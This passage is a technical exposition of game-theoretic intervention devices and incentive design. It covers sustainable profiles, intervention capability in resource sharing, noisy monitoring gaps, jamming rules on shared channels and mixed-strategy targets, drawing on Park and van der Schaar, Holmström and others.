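u₀(f(a), a) ≤ u₀(none, a) ≤ u₀(none, a*).

The right-hand side is the manager's payoff from a* under its extreme rule, where the device does nothing as long as the players comply. Punishment never happens, so it doesn't reduce this payoff. If the manager's favorite profile passes the test, the manager does as well as if it could dictate the players' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is then 3, compared with 2.85 under the noisy-signal rule with s = 1 and t = 0.5.

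The threat works only if the manager commits to it. The manager prefers doing nothing at every action profile, including those where a player has deviated, so a manager who could decide afterwards would never punish. *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control* points out that the players would foresee this and behave as if the device did not exist.

### Strength becomes the limit

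Even when the device sees every action exactly, it can't sustain every profile. The remaining obstacle is the limit on how much harm it can do to a deviator.

Suppose the device in the prisoner's dilemma can take away at most a fraction c of both players' payoffs. A lone defector from (C,C) then gets at least 4(1 − c), so (C,C) is sustainable if c is at least 25%. Sustaining (C,D) requires a c of at least 50%, because player 1 can raise their payoff from 0.5 to 1 by defecting if the device does not intervene. A device with c = 20% cannot sustain (C,C), however well it observes the players.

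Xiao and colleagues calculate how strong the intervention must be in power control. Each user wants the highest possible ratio of its own received signal to interference plus noise. If a user's target is half of its maximum power, cheating can double the signal, so the device must be able to double the interference plus noise at that user's receiver. If the target is a tenth of the maximum, the required increase is tenfold. No device can keep a user silent, because silence gives a ratio of zero and any transmission gives more.

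They also compare a device that measures each user's power with one that measures only the total power it receives. Both need the same strength to sustain a given target, for the same reason as with counting defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. But other profiles can produce the same total, so with three or more users to restrain, linear rules based on the total can almost never make the target the only equilibrium.

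The defector's identity matters more when the device has to target a particular player. Suppose ten players each get 3 if all cooperate, a lone defector gets 4, and the device can cancel one player's payoff. If the device observes who defected, the defector gets 0. If it observes only that someone defected and picks a player at random, a lone defector still expects 3.6, which is more than 3, so a player will defect.

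### Sharing a resource

Park and van der Schaar calculate the minimum strength for a game in which N players share a resource. Player i chooses a level of use a_i, and the device can add its own use a₀, up to a maximum that is its intervention capability. The quality of the resource falls with total use:

quality = q − b(a₀ + a₁ + … + a_N), or zero if this is negative,

where q and b are positive constants. Each player's payoff is quality times own use, and the manager's payoff is the average of the players' payoffs. With two players and no device, this is the textbook model of two firms that choose how much to produce, with quality in the role of the price.

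Without a device, a player who expects the others to use R in total does best by using (q − bR)/(2b). If all players do this, each uses q/((N+1)b). But the players' total payoff, which is total use times quality, is highest when total use is q/(2b). If they share this equally, each uses only q/(2Nb), and the average payoff is q²/(4Nb).

To find out whether a device can sustain this equal split, suppose that one player deviates and the device responds with its full capability K. The other N − 1 players still use q/2Nb each. If the deviator uses x, the quality is M − bx, where

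M = q − bK − (N − 1)q/2N = (N + 1)q/2N − bK.

The deviator's payoff x(M − bx) is highest at x = M/2b, where it equals M²/4b. The extreme rule sustains the target if this is no more than the payoff from complying:

M²/4b ≤ q²/4Nb, which means M ≤ q/√N.

Substituting for M and solving for K gives

K ≥ (√N − 1)² q/2Nb.

This is the minimum capability the device needs to sustain the social optimum. Splitting the same total unequally cannot lower this minimum, because a player with a smaller share has a stronger reason to deviate.

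With N = 2, q = 12 and b = 1, each player uses 4 without a device and gets 16. At the optimum, each uses 3 and gets 18. Without a device, a player who deviates from the optimum does best by using 4.5, which gives a payoff of 20.25, a gain of 2.25. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.51, roughly a sixth of what one complying player uses. This is enough to remove the gain because each unit the device uses lowers quality by 1, which reduces the payoff of a deviator who uses more than 4 units by more than 4.

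Even a device below the threshold can be useful. A device with a capability of only 0.1 can't sustain (3,3), but it can lower both players' actions from 4 to about 3.57, which raises their payoffs to about 17.35. That is two thirds of the possible improvement with a fifth of the capability needed to sustain (3,3). Players gain very little from deviating near the equilibrium without a device, so a small threat can reduce their actions substantially.

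Above the threshold, more strength doesn't raise the average payoff further, but it allows more ways of dividing the total. At a capability of 2, for instance, the device can sustain any division of 6 in which the smaller share is at least about 1.07. The choice among these divisions doesn't matter to a manager who cares only about the average, but it does matter to one who cares about fairness or wants to favour somebody.

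Every profile is sustainable if the device's capability is at least 12. The device can then reduce quality to zero whatever the players do, which leaves a deviator with zero, the lowest possible payoff. A capability below 12 is not enough for all profiles. At (0,0), for example, each player gets nothing and could gain by using a little of the resource unless the device reduced its quality to zero.

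### More players need a stronger device

The table keeps q = 12 and b = 1 and varies the number of players.

| Players | Use per player, no device | Use per player, optimum | Average payoff, no device | Average payoff, optimum | Minimum capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 18 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5.76 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.6 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.36 | 4.86 |

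The device must be able to use (√N − 1)² times as much as one complying player. With four players, it must be able to use as much as one of them, and with ten, almost five times as much. As N grows, the threshold rises by less with each extra player and approaches q/2b, the players' total use at the optimum, which is 6 here.

The limit makes sense for a very large group because each player's share at the optimum is close to zero, and so is the payoff from complying. To deter deviation, the device has to leave a deviator with almost nothing. The other players' use lowers quality from 12 to about 6, so the device has to be able to remove the rest.

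The larger device can also bring a larger proportional gain in payoffs. Without intervention, two players reach 89% of the best average payoff, ten reach 33%, and a hundred reach 4%.

### The equilibrium at (12,12)

Park and van der Schaar published the two-player example twice, and the versions differ on what is sustainable when the device has no capability. The 2010 preprint lists only (4,4), while the later paper also lists (12,12).

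The later paper's claim is correct when each player can use up to 12, as in both papers. If one player uses 12, quality is zero whatever the other does, so the other loses nothing by using 12 too. (12,12) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, like the collapse on the shared channel in which everyone transmits all the time. The only other pure equilibrium is (4,4), because each player has a single best reply when the other uses less than 12, and these replies are consistent only at (4,4). The preprint's claim would be correct if the maximum use were slightly below 12, because a player could then always get something by cutting back.

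No intervention rule can remove the equilibrium at (12,12), since intervention can only lower quality and quality is already zero. With more players, such an equilibrium arises at lower use per player. With ten players, it arises whenever each uses 4/3 or more, because any nine of them then use up the whole resource. That is only about a fifth more than the 1.09 each would use in the ordinary equilibrium without a device.

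## What can be sustained when the device sees only noisy signals, and at what cost?

A device that observes actions exactly only has to threaten punishment. When signals are noisy, bad ones sometimes follow good behaviour, but a device that ignored them would deter nobody, so it has to punish compliant players some of the time. Park and van der Schaar prove that, under fairly weak conditions, no rule completely avoids the resulting loss.

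### The gap result

Let v̄₀ be the highest expected payoff the manager could get by dictating the players' actions, and let v₀* be the highest it can get from an attainable pair. Write "none" for the rule under which the device never intervenes. The result needs four assumptions:

1. The numbers of players, actions and signals are finite.
2. The monitoring technology has full support, meaning that every signal has positive probability under every action profile.
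3. Whatever the players do and whatever signal arises, the manager strictly prefers the device to do nothing.
4. No profile that would give the manager v̄₀ without intervention is a Nash equilibrium without intervention.

Then v₀* is strictly less than v̄₀. To prove it, suppose instead that the two are equal.

- Since the game is finite, a best attainable pair (f, α) exists, and it gives the manager exactly v̄₀. This step uses assumption 1.
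- If the players kept to α and the device never intervened, the manager would do at least as well, by assumption 3. Nothing exceeds v̄₀, so v̄₀ = v₀(f, α) ≤ v₀(none, α) ≤ v̄₀, and all of these are equal.
- By assumption 2, every signal has positive probability at α. If f intervened after any of them, even occasionally, the manager would be strictly worse off than under "none", by assumption 3. Since the two payoffs are equal, f never intervenes.
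- But f sustains α, so α is an equilibrium without intervention and gives the manager v̄₀. This contradicts assumption 4.

The prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal meets all four assumptions. The manager's best outcome is (C,C), with an average payoff of 3, and (C,C) is not an equilibrium without the device. So every rule falls short of 3, but the proof doesn't show by how much.

### The price of (C,C)

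Let p be the chance of a good signal when both players cooperate and q the chance when one of them defects, with p greater than q. As before, the device leaves the payoffs alone with probability s after a good signal and t after a bad one. Cooperation is a best reply to cooperation if

3[ps + (1 − p)t] ≥ 4[qs + (1 − q)t], which rearranges to (3p − 4q)s ≥ (1 + 3p − 4q)t.

The factor multiplying t equals 4(1 − q) − 3(1 − p), which is always positive. If 3p < 4q, the good signal falls below the 4/3 threshold from the earlier test, and only a complete shut-off sustains (C,C).

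If 3p is at least 4q, raising s makes the constraint easier to meet and also raises the players' payoffs, so the best rule has s = 1. The best t is the largest one the constraint allows:

t = (3p − 4q)/(1 + 3p − 4q).

Each player then gets 3[p + (1 − p)t], which is 3(1 − p)/(1 + 3p − 4q) less than 3. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, t is 0.524 and the payoff is 2.857, so noise lowers each player's payoff by just under 5%. No other pure profile gives the manager as much, since (D,D) yields 1 and the device can sustain (C,D) only trivially.

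The next table shows how the loss depends on the two kinds of error.

| Chance of "good", both cooperate (p) | Chance of "good", one defects (q) | Best t | Payoff at (C,C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.730 | 2.919 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.524 | 2.857 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 (and s = 0) | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.578 | 2.987 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.583 | 3 |

False alarms matter more here than missed defections. Even if every defection produced a bad signal, the loss would only fall from 0.143 to 0.081, because the device would still sometimes shut off cooperating players. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% nearly eliminates the loss. The device can sustain (C,C) at a payoff of at least 2.7 up to q = 0.675, but just beyond that the payoff drops to zero, and a manager would do better to leave the players at (D,D).

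In the gatekeeper game of Park and van der Schaar, the loss is smaller still. Suppose light use by both users gives high quality with probability 0.96. The best rule never intervenes after high quality and stops the service about 80% of the time after low quality. The average payoff is then 4.81, against 4.84 if the users simply obeyed and 4.28 without a device. Punishment is cheap in this game because low-quality service is worth only a fifth as much as high-quality service, so stopping it destroys little. (At 0.94, where light use fails the test, the device can still sustain a mixed profile at a positive payoff.)

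If the players are expected to cooperate, and do, everyone knows that a bad signal is a false alarm, yet the device still punishes them. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, makes this point about employment contracts. The best contract rewards and punishes as though the employer were inferring from the results how hard the employee had worked, even though the employer already knows that the contract makes hard work the employee's best choice. The device has to respond to the signal as if it were evidence of what the players did, because they would behave differently if it didn't.

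### Signals that only a deviation can produce

The full-support assumption fails in the last row of the table. When p = 1, a bad signal never follows mutual cooperation, so the device can punish it without harming a cooperating player, and the gap disappears. Observation is still far from exact, since the device misses 40% of lone defections.

Holmström gives a version with continuous effort. A worker chooses effort e, and output is e plus a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer pays a fixed wage if output is at least the desired effort e*, and imposes a penalty otherwise. A worker who supplies e* never produces less than e*, so output below e* proves that the worker slacked, and only workers who slack risk the penalty.

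A small reduction in effort is hard to detect in this model, but it saves the worker little. Suppose effort e costs the worker e²/2 and e* is 1. Reducing effort by 0.1 saves 0.095 and carries a 10% risk of the penalty, so a penalty that the worker counts as a loss of 1 is enough to deter it. The same penalty also deters larger reductions.

Conclusive evidence of defection doesn't help if it arises too rarely for the device's strength. Suppose p = 1 and q = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. A bad signal then proves that somebody defected, but if a shut-off strikes only after bad signals, a lone defector still gets 4 at least 90% of the time, for an average of at least 3.6. To bring that average below 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, the shut-off would also have to strike after good signals. A fine of 10 after a bad signal would deter defection and would never be imposed when both players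 cooperate.

### Rare and enormous penalties

The gap can also shrink towards zero, without ever closing, if both the penalties and the strength of the evidence are unlimited. This result comes from Mirrlees (1999), *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, which dates from 1975. Holmström's lecture explains it with a worker whose output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a higher mean if the worker makes an effort. The employer pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a cut-off, and then imposes a penalty. Lowering the cut-off makes the penalty rarer, so it has to be harsher to keep the worker making an effort, but the worker's expected loss from it falls.

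For example, let the standard deviation be 1, the mean be 1 with effort and 0 without, and the worker's cost of effort be 1.

| Cut-off | Chance of penalty with effort | Chance without effort | Penalty needed | Expected loss with effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.167 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.009 |

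This works because very low output is overwhelming evidence against effort. At the first cut-off, the penalty is 7 times as likely without effort as with it, and at the last it is about 110 times as likely. If L is this ratio, the smallest penalty that deters shirking costs a diligent worker an expected 1/(L − 1), which approaches zero as L grows. (The published abstract of Mirrlees's paper refers to "bounded" utility, but the construction needs penalties without limit, and Holmström describes the worker's utility as unbounded below.)

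Even unlimited fines alone would not eliminate the expected loss from noisy signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bad signal is 6 times as likely after one defection as after none, and no rule can improve on that ratio. If the device could only fine the players, the expected fine at (C,C) would therefore be at least 1/(6 − 1) = 0.2. The shut-off has a smaller expected loss, 0.143, because it takes 4 from a defector and only 3 from a cooperating player. With finitely many signals and full support, this likelihood ratio is always bounded, so making the device stronger eventually stops helping.

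Holmström calls the Mirrlees example extremely unrealistic. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), he restricts payments to a finite range, partly because without such limits there may always be a better contract and so no best one. He then proves that if the probabilities of the outcomes vary smoothly with effort, the best contract is strictly worse than what the parties could achieve if effort were observable.

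The loss in his model comes instead from the worker's dislike of risk, since pay that depends on noisy results is risky. The employer doesn't destroy anything. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. Under noise, the best contract induces only half the effort that would be best if effort were observable, and total welfare falls by a quarter. So noise can change which level of effort is best to aim for, as well as how much welfare is lost in achieving it.

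### Which signals to punish

It is obvious which signal to punish when there are only two, but the listening device of Park and van der Schaar can receive many. It counts the number k of idle slots in a test phase, the first t slots of a period of T, and then jams with probability f(k) until the period ends. Each of the N users picks a transmission probability, either 1/N or a higher one, and keeps it throughout the period.

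In the example from the earlier test, with five users, 100 slots and transmission probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a slot is idle with probability 0.328 if everyone complies and 0.082 if one user defects. Without jamming, a complier gets c = 0.082 packets through per slot and a lone defector gets d = 0.328. These equal the idle probabilities only because 0.2 and 0.8 sum to 1. If all five users defected, as they would without a device, together they would get only 0.0064 packets through per slot.

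Let λ(k) be the probability of k idle slots in the test phase when everyone complies, and μ(k) the probability when one user defects. The manager wants to jam compliers as little as possible while still deterring defection, which gives a linear programme:

minimise Σ λ(k) f(k)

subject to [(T − t)/T] · Σ [d·μ(k) − c·λ(k)] · f(k) ≥ d − c, and 0 ≤ f(k) ≤ 1 for every k.

The left-hand side of the constraint is how much more throughput jamming takes from a defector than from a complier, and the right-hand side is what a defector gains when there is no jamming. The two sides are equal under the best rule, because otherwise the device could jam a little less after some count and still deter defection.

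To find the best rule, we can treat each count as something the manager buys. Jamming after count k costs λ(k), and it contributes deterrence in proportion to d·μ(k) − c·λ(k). Deterrence per unit of cost is therefore proportional to

d·L(k) − c, where L(k) = μ(k)/λ(k).

The likelihood ratio L(k) is how many times more probable a count of k is under a defection than under compliance. The manager should jam fully after the count with the highest ratio, then after the count with the next highest, and so on until there is just enough deterrence. The last count may need only partial jamming. Under any other rule, the manager could shift some jamming from a count with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio, keeping the same deterrence while jamming compliers less.

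In this example, each additional idle slot divides the likelihood ratio by about 5.5, so the ratio is highest at 0 idle slots, then 1, then 2. The best rule is therefore a cut-off under which the device jams after low counts, leaves the channel alone after high counts, and possibly randomises at the boundary.

A cut-off on the raw signal is best only because the ratio falls steadily as the count rises. Holmström describes a case where it doesn't. If output depends on whether times are good or bad, a fairly high output may be a sign that the worker slacked in good times, while a lower one is a sign of hard work in bad times. The best contract then pays more for the lower output.

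His contracts also grade the penalty by the strength of the evidence, whereas the jammer mostly jams fully or not at all. This is because spreading a punishment over more signals helps a worker who dislikes risk, but has no benefit when, as here, the users care only about their average throughput.

### How long to listen

Park and van der Schaar also let the manager choose the length of the test phase. A longer test gives better evidence but leaves less time for punishment. Lengths from 2 to 20 slots can sustain compliance, and the best is 18, with a total throughput of 0.37 packets per slot. Without noise, the throughput would be 0.41.

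Solving the linear programme for several lengths gives the following rules.

| Test phase (slots) | Best rule | Chance of jamming if all comply | Chance of jamming if one defects | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jam at 0 idle slots, and 88% of the time at 1 | 84% | 98% | 0.07 |
| 5 | Jam at 0, and 83% of the time at 1 | 41% | 89% | 0.25 |
| 10 | Jam at 0 or 1, and 55% of the time at 2 | 22% | 89% | 0.33 |
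| 18 | Jam at 0 to 2, and 97% of the time at 3 | 11% | 94% | 0.37 |
| 20 | Jam at 0 to 3, and 96% of the time at 4 | 16% | 98% | 0.36 |

With 2 slots, the device can barely distinguish compliance from defection and has to jam most of the time whether or not users comply. Even so, the users' throughput is about eleven times what it would be without a device. Most of the improvement from adding slots comes early, and with 10 to 20 slots, throughput is at least 80% of the noise-free level.

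Delay doesn't enter the cost directly. Let l be the chance of jamming a defector divided by the chance of jamming compliers. Since the incentive constraint holds with equality, the share of throughput that compliers lose is

(d − c)/(d·l − c),

which depends on the test phase only through l. Longer listening raises the ratio for any given count. But a defector also has more slots to profit from before jamming begins, so the device must jam more often afterwards, and to do this it has to act on weaker evidence. From 18 to 20 slots, the second effect wins, and l falls from 8.7 to 6.1. The same formula gives the loss in the prisoner's dilemma: with c = 3, d = 4 and l = 6, players lose 1/21 of their payoff, which is the 0.143 found above.

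At 20 slots, the device jams even after counting four idle slots, which is only 0.57 times as likely under a defection as under compliance. Jamming then still helps deter defection because it takes four times as much throughput from a defector as from a complier. It therefore helps after any count that is more than one quarter as likely under a defection as under compliance.

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that users can't change their behaviour during the period. Against the best rule with 18 slots, a user who complied during the test phase and then defected would get about 0.25 packets per slot through, compared with 0.075 for complying throughout. Holmström raises the same problem with sales bonuses, and argues that rules with a sharp cut-off do badly once people can adjust during the period. For example, a salesperson who can see during the month whether the target is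 within reach may push sales into the next month. A jammer on a real channel would probably need to keep listening, or keep the timing of its test phase secret.

### Charges average out and mistaken jamming does not

Monetary incentives can avoid the gap result because they need not satisfy assumption 3. Suppose the manager of the prisoner's dilemma fines each player 1.8 after a bad signal and pays each a bonus of 0.2 after a good one. If both cooperate, the expected bonus is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the expected fine is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so each player still expects 3 despite the noise, and the manager breaks even on average. A lone defector expects a net loss of 1 from the fines and bonuses, which cancels the gain from defecting. A shut-off device can't replicate this scheme, because it can at best leave payoffs unchanged after a good signal and so can't compensate players for mistaken punishments.

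Canzian and colleagues found the same asymmetry on a shared channel where the device estimates each user's transmission probability to within 0.1. Their pricing scheme charges each user in proportion to the estimate. The estimates are right on average, so the average charge is right too. Their intervention device jams the acknowledgements sent to a user whose estimate exceeds a target, so the user loses packets when the estimate is too high but gets no extra packets when it is too low.

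The size of this loss depends on who knows about the errors. If users believe observation is exact, they transmit at the target, and roughly half of the estimates exceed it. Under the gentlest linear rule that deters overuse, the device then blocks an average of 12.5% of each user's successful packets with five users and 25% with ten.

If users know about the errors, the designer can do better with a sharp cut-off set 0.1 above the desired transmission probability, p*. A user who transmits at p* is never jammed, because no error is large enough to push the estimate past the cut-off. This is another case of a signal that only a deviation can produce. A user who raises the probability by a small amount x gains a fraction x/p* but loses everything with probability x/0.2. Transmitting at p* is therefore best when p* is at least 0.2. Since p* is one divided by the number of users, the device achieves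 the maximum welfare with up to five users.

With more users, p* falls below 0.2 and the risk no longer outweighs the gain. The rule that Canzian and colleagues use for this case leaves everyone transmitting with probability 0.2 regardless of the number of users, so collisions increase as users are added. Beyond 15 users, pricing gives higher welfare. When the maximum error is 0.2 instead of 0.1, intervention does better only with fewer than nine users. Canzian and colleagues also searched numerically for the best linear intervention rule and found that, with more than nine users, it is better to set a lower cut-off and accept some mistaken jamming. With that rule and an error of 0.1, pricing could start to do better than intervention only at 15 users or more.

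Not counting the money collected as a benefit has a large effect on these comparisons. With identical users and exact observation, the optimal charge lowers each user's satisfaction as much as a 63% cut in throughput would. This is why intervention beats pricing whenever the users are unaware of the errors, even though intervention blocks up to half of their packets. If the manager returned the money in fixed sums that didn't depend on behaviour, pricing would match intervention with up to five informed users and beat it with six or more.

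The averaging argument requires that the charge be proportional to the estimate, that estimates be right on average, and that users care only about the average amount they pay. The second condition fails above ten users, because estimates can't fall below zero and the errors no longer cancel. With 20 users who each transmit 5% of the time, the average charge is 12.5% too high. The third condition fails for users who dislike risk. An unpredictable bill makes them worse off even when it is correct on average, as risk does for the worker in Holmstrom's model.

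## What changes when the target is a mixed profile?

A manager can also recommend that players randomise, for instance that each cooperate with probability one half. A player who randomises must be indifferent among all the actions the target calls for. If one of them paid more than another, the player would gain by always choosing it. In the linear programme, each action that the target uses therefore brings an equation instead of an inequality:

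v_i(f, a_i, α*₋ᵢ) = v_i(f, α*) for every action a_i that player i should sometimes take.

Actions that the target never uses only need to give a payoff no higher than the actions it does use. In some games, the players are already indifferent between the actions they mix without a device. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each player is indifferent between heads and tails when the other tosses a fair coin. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the device has to make defection worse until the players are indifferent.

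### Seeing the action but not the coin toss

Even with exact observation, the device cannot distinguish a player who always defects from one who randomized as recommended and happened to defect. If both players should sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, every combination of actions is consistent with compliance, so the device cannot single out a deviator to punish. The extreme rule, which determined which pure targets can be sustained, therefore has no counterpart for mixed targets. Any intervention will sometimes punish players who followed the manager's recommendation.

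Take the prisoner's dilemma with the shut-off device, exact observation and a target under which each player cooperates half the time. Let k₂, k₁ and k₀ be the probabilities that the device leaves the payoffs alone when two, one or none of the players cooperate. Using the same k₁ whoever defects treats the players alike. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time,

cooperating yields 1.5k₂ + 0.25k₁, and defecting yields 2k₁ + 0.5k₀.

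Cooperating and defecting give the same expected payoff if 1.5k₂ = 1.75k₁ + 0.5k₀. Raising k₂ increases the payoff from cooperating and allows a larger k₁, so the best rule has k₂ = 1. It also has k₀ = 0, because that allows the largest k₁, which is 6/7. The device does nothing after (C,C), shuts everything off with probability 1/7 after one defection, and always shuts everything off after two. Each player expects 12/7, or about 1.71. Without the device, the same coin tosses would give each player 2.125. The payoff is lower with the device because it shuts everything off about 32% of the time, even though nobody has disobeyed.

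Indifference also limits the payoffs that any such rule can achieve. The device can only lower payoffs, and every action in the mixture must yield the same payoff, so a player never gets more than the worst of these actions would yield without intervention. In this example, the worst action is cooperating, which yields 1.75. A device that could cancel one player's payoff without affecting the other's would reach this limit by cancelling a defector's payoff 30% of the time, which lowers the payoff from defecting from 2.5 to 1.75. The shut-off device falls slightly short because it also lowers the cooperator's payoff when only one player defects.

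The next table gives the best rule of this kind for several targets.

| Chance that each player cooperates | k₁ | k₀ | Payoff under the best rule | Payoff if players simply obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0 | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0 | 2.74 | 2.85 |
| 100% | 0.75 or less | any | 3 | 3 |

Players who cooperate some of the time, but less than 20%, do worse than at (D,D). At (D,D) the device doesn't have to intervene. Once the target includes any cooperation, defectors must get as little as cooperators do, and a cooperator facing a defector gets only 0.5.

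With this device and exact observation, the manager has no reason to choose a mixture. The average payoff from a mixture cannot exceed that of the best pure profile, and the device can sustain the best pure profile without ever intervening. Even the rule designed for the 50% target also sustains (C,D) and (D,C), where the average payoff is 1.93, higher than at the target. A mixture can be the best option under exact observation only if the device is too weak to sustain the good pure profiles.

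### A case where mixing helps

Noise can make a mixture worthwhile. In the gatekeeper game of Park and van der Schaar, a user's payoff is service quality times usage, where usage is 1 (light) or 1.19 (heavy). Quality is 5 or 1. The probability that it is 5 is p if both users choose light use, 0.8 if one chooses heavy use, and 0.65 if both do. Without a gatekeeper, both choose heavy use, and each gets an expected payoff of 3.6 × 1.19 = 4.28.

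Suppose each user should choose light use with probability x. A light user then gets high quality with probability L, and a heavy user with probability H, where

L = px + 0.8(1 − x) and H = 0.8x + 0.65(1 − x).

As before, let s and t be the probabilities that the device does nothing after a good signal (here high quality) and a bad one. Light use yields 5Ls + (1 − L)t, and heavy use yields 1.19 × [5Hs + (1 − H)t]. These are equal if

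5(L − 1.19H)s = [1.19(1 − H) − (1 − L)]t.

The bracket on the right is positive because H is less than L, so the ratio test for (C,C) carries over, applied to averages over what the other user might do. The gatekeeper can sustain the mixture at a positive payoff exactly when high quality is at least 1.19 times as likely for a light user as for a heavy one. Substituting for L and H gives

(p − 0.952)x + 0.0265(1 − x) ≥ 0.

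If p is at least 0.952, every x satisfies this. If p is lower, x can be at most

ᾱ = 0.0265/(0.9785 − p).

At ᾱ the best rule has s = 1 and t = 0, so the gatekeeper always stops the service after low quality and never after high quality. Each user then gets 5L. When p is above about 0.886, Park and van der Schaar's formulas imply that the payoff under the best rule rises with x, so the best mixture has the most light use.

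| p | Highest sustainable chance of light use | Payoff there | Payoff without a gatekeeper | Payoff if both simply chose light use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34% | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.60 |
| 0.94 | 69% | 4.48 | 4.28 | 4.76 |
| 0.96 | 100% | 4.81 | 4.28 | 4.84 |

At p = 0.90, the gatekeeper does best by not intervening. At 0.94, the mixture with 69% light use is best, and at 0.96 pure light use is best. Mixing is better than both alternatives when p is between roughly 0.922 and 0.952. In that range, a manager who considered only the two symmetric pure profiles would get only 4.28.

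The mixture at p = 0.94 falls 0.28 short of what obedient users would get. About 0.12 of this comes from the heavy use included in the target. The other 0.16 comes from stopping the service after low quality, which happens 15% of the time.

The three results depend on Park and van der Schaar's assumption that the manager wants to treat the users alike. Suppose instead that one user should choose light use and the other heavy use. A gatekeeper that always lets the service continue after high quality, and 61% of the time after low quality, sustains this pure profile at all three values of p. The light user gets 4.12 and the heavy user 4.91, for an average of 4.51. That beats both no intervention at 0.90 and the mixture at 0.94, although the light user would be better off with no gatekeeper. A manager could make the arrangement fair in advance by publicly tossing a coin to assign the heavy role.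 This goes beyond the model, in which the recommended actions are independent, but Park and van der Schaar mention correlated recommendations as a direction for future work.

### Why some defection makes the signal more useful

At p = 0.94, pure light use fails because a user who switches to heavy use lowers the chance of high quality only from 0.94 to 0.80, a ratio of 1.175, which is just under the required 1.19. If the other user is already a heavy user, the same switch lowers the chance from 0.80 to 0.65, a ratio of 1.23. Including some heavy use in the target therefore raises the average ratio, which reaches the required 1.19 at 69% light use.

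Low quality follows the opposite pattern. A switch to heavy use makes it 3.3 times as likely if the other user is light, but only 1.75 times as likely if the other is heavy. By this measure, the evidence against a deviator is stronger when the other user complies with pure light use. The gatekeeper still cannot deter heavy use, because it already takes everything it can after low quality and heavy use gives a higher payoff when quality is high. Mixing therefore makes up for a weak punishment as much as for a poor signal. A device that could fine each user 1.7 after low quality would sustain pure light use at p = 0.94 and leave each user with 4.66, more than the mixture does.

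Asymmetric pure profiles aren't always the better alternative. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal, but raise the chance of a good signal after one defection from 0.4 to 0.7. The shut-off device can then sustain (C,C) only by destroying everything. It can sustain (C,D) with an average payoff of 1.8 and (D,D) with 1. But suppose it always shuts everything off after a bad signal and never after a good one. Multiplying each payoff by the chance of a good signal gives this induced game:

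| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2.7, 2.7 | 0.35, 2.8 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2.8, 0.35 | 0.1, 0.1 |

A player gains 0.1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 0.25 by defecting against a defector, so they are indifferent when the other player cooperates 5/7 of the time. If both players cooperate 5/7 of the time, each gets about 2.03, which is better than every pure profile, including the unequal ones. Cooperating instead of defecting makes a good signal seven times as likely against a defector, but only 1.29 times as likely against a cooperator.

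### What players know about their own actions

The same idea appears in work on repeated games, where players punish one another through their later actions. *Check Your Partners' Behavior by Randomization* (Kandori, 1999) compares it with random auditing, which also extracts more information from a limited number of observations. The paper studies a version of a well-known partnership game in which efficiency had seemed impossible. It shows that players who randomise can reach efficiency if their later behaviour depends on their own actions as well as on the signal.

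An example in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that last condition matters. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other does. The chance of a good signal is 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. If the players are very patient, react only to the public signal and never randomise, the best equal payoff is 1. Randomising raises it to (7 − √15)/3, about 1.04.

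A device that fines the two players equally after a bad signal can reproduce both numbers. If the target is (C,C), a defection raises the chance of a bad signal by only 0.1, so the fine must be 10, and cooperating players lose 1 of their payoff of 2 in expected fines. If each player instead defects 5% of the time, a defection raises that chance by 0.13 on average, and a fine of 7.7 is enough. The smaller fine raises expected payoffs slightly more than the extra defections lower them.

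The gain is small because players are punished after every bad signal, including the many that reveal little. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Obara (2006) find that players can sometimes use the information better and come closer to efficiency with private strategies, which depend on a player's own past actions as well as on the public signals. Their equilibrium for the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs only two states per player, and a player's best strategy does not depend on which state the other is in. Obara's earlier *Private Strategy and Efficiency* (2000) constructs such an equilibrium for partnerships with only two public signals and shows that it beats the best symmetric equilibrium in public strategies.

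The example in Cavounidis and colleagues illustrates the advantage. For a player who has just cooperated, a bad signal is twice as likely if the partner defected as if the partner cooperated (0.2 against 0.1). For a player who has just defected, it is 4.5 times as likely (0.9 against 0.2). If players punish their partner only after a bad signal that follows their own defection, deterring a gain of 1 lowers a cooperating partner's expected payoff by 0.2/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.29, instead of 1. Payoffs could then come close to 1.71 if defections are rare. But the rarer defections are, the harsher the punishments must be, since there are fewer occasions to punish.

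Park and van der Schaar cite Kandori and Obara for the advantage of mixed actions, but an intervention device that observes only the signal gets only part of that advantage. The device can benefit from a signal that is more informative on average, but it can't observe whether a player defected, so it must respond to all bad signals in the same way.

### How robust is the indifference?

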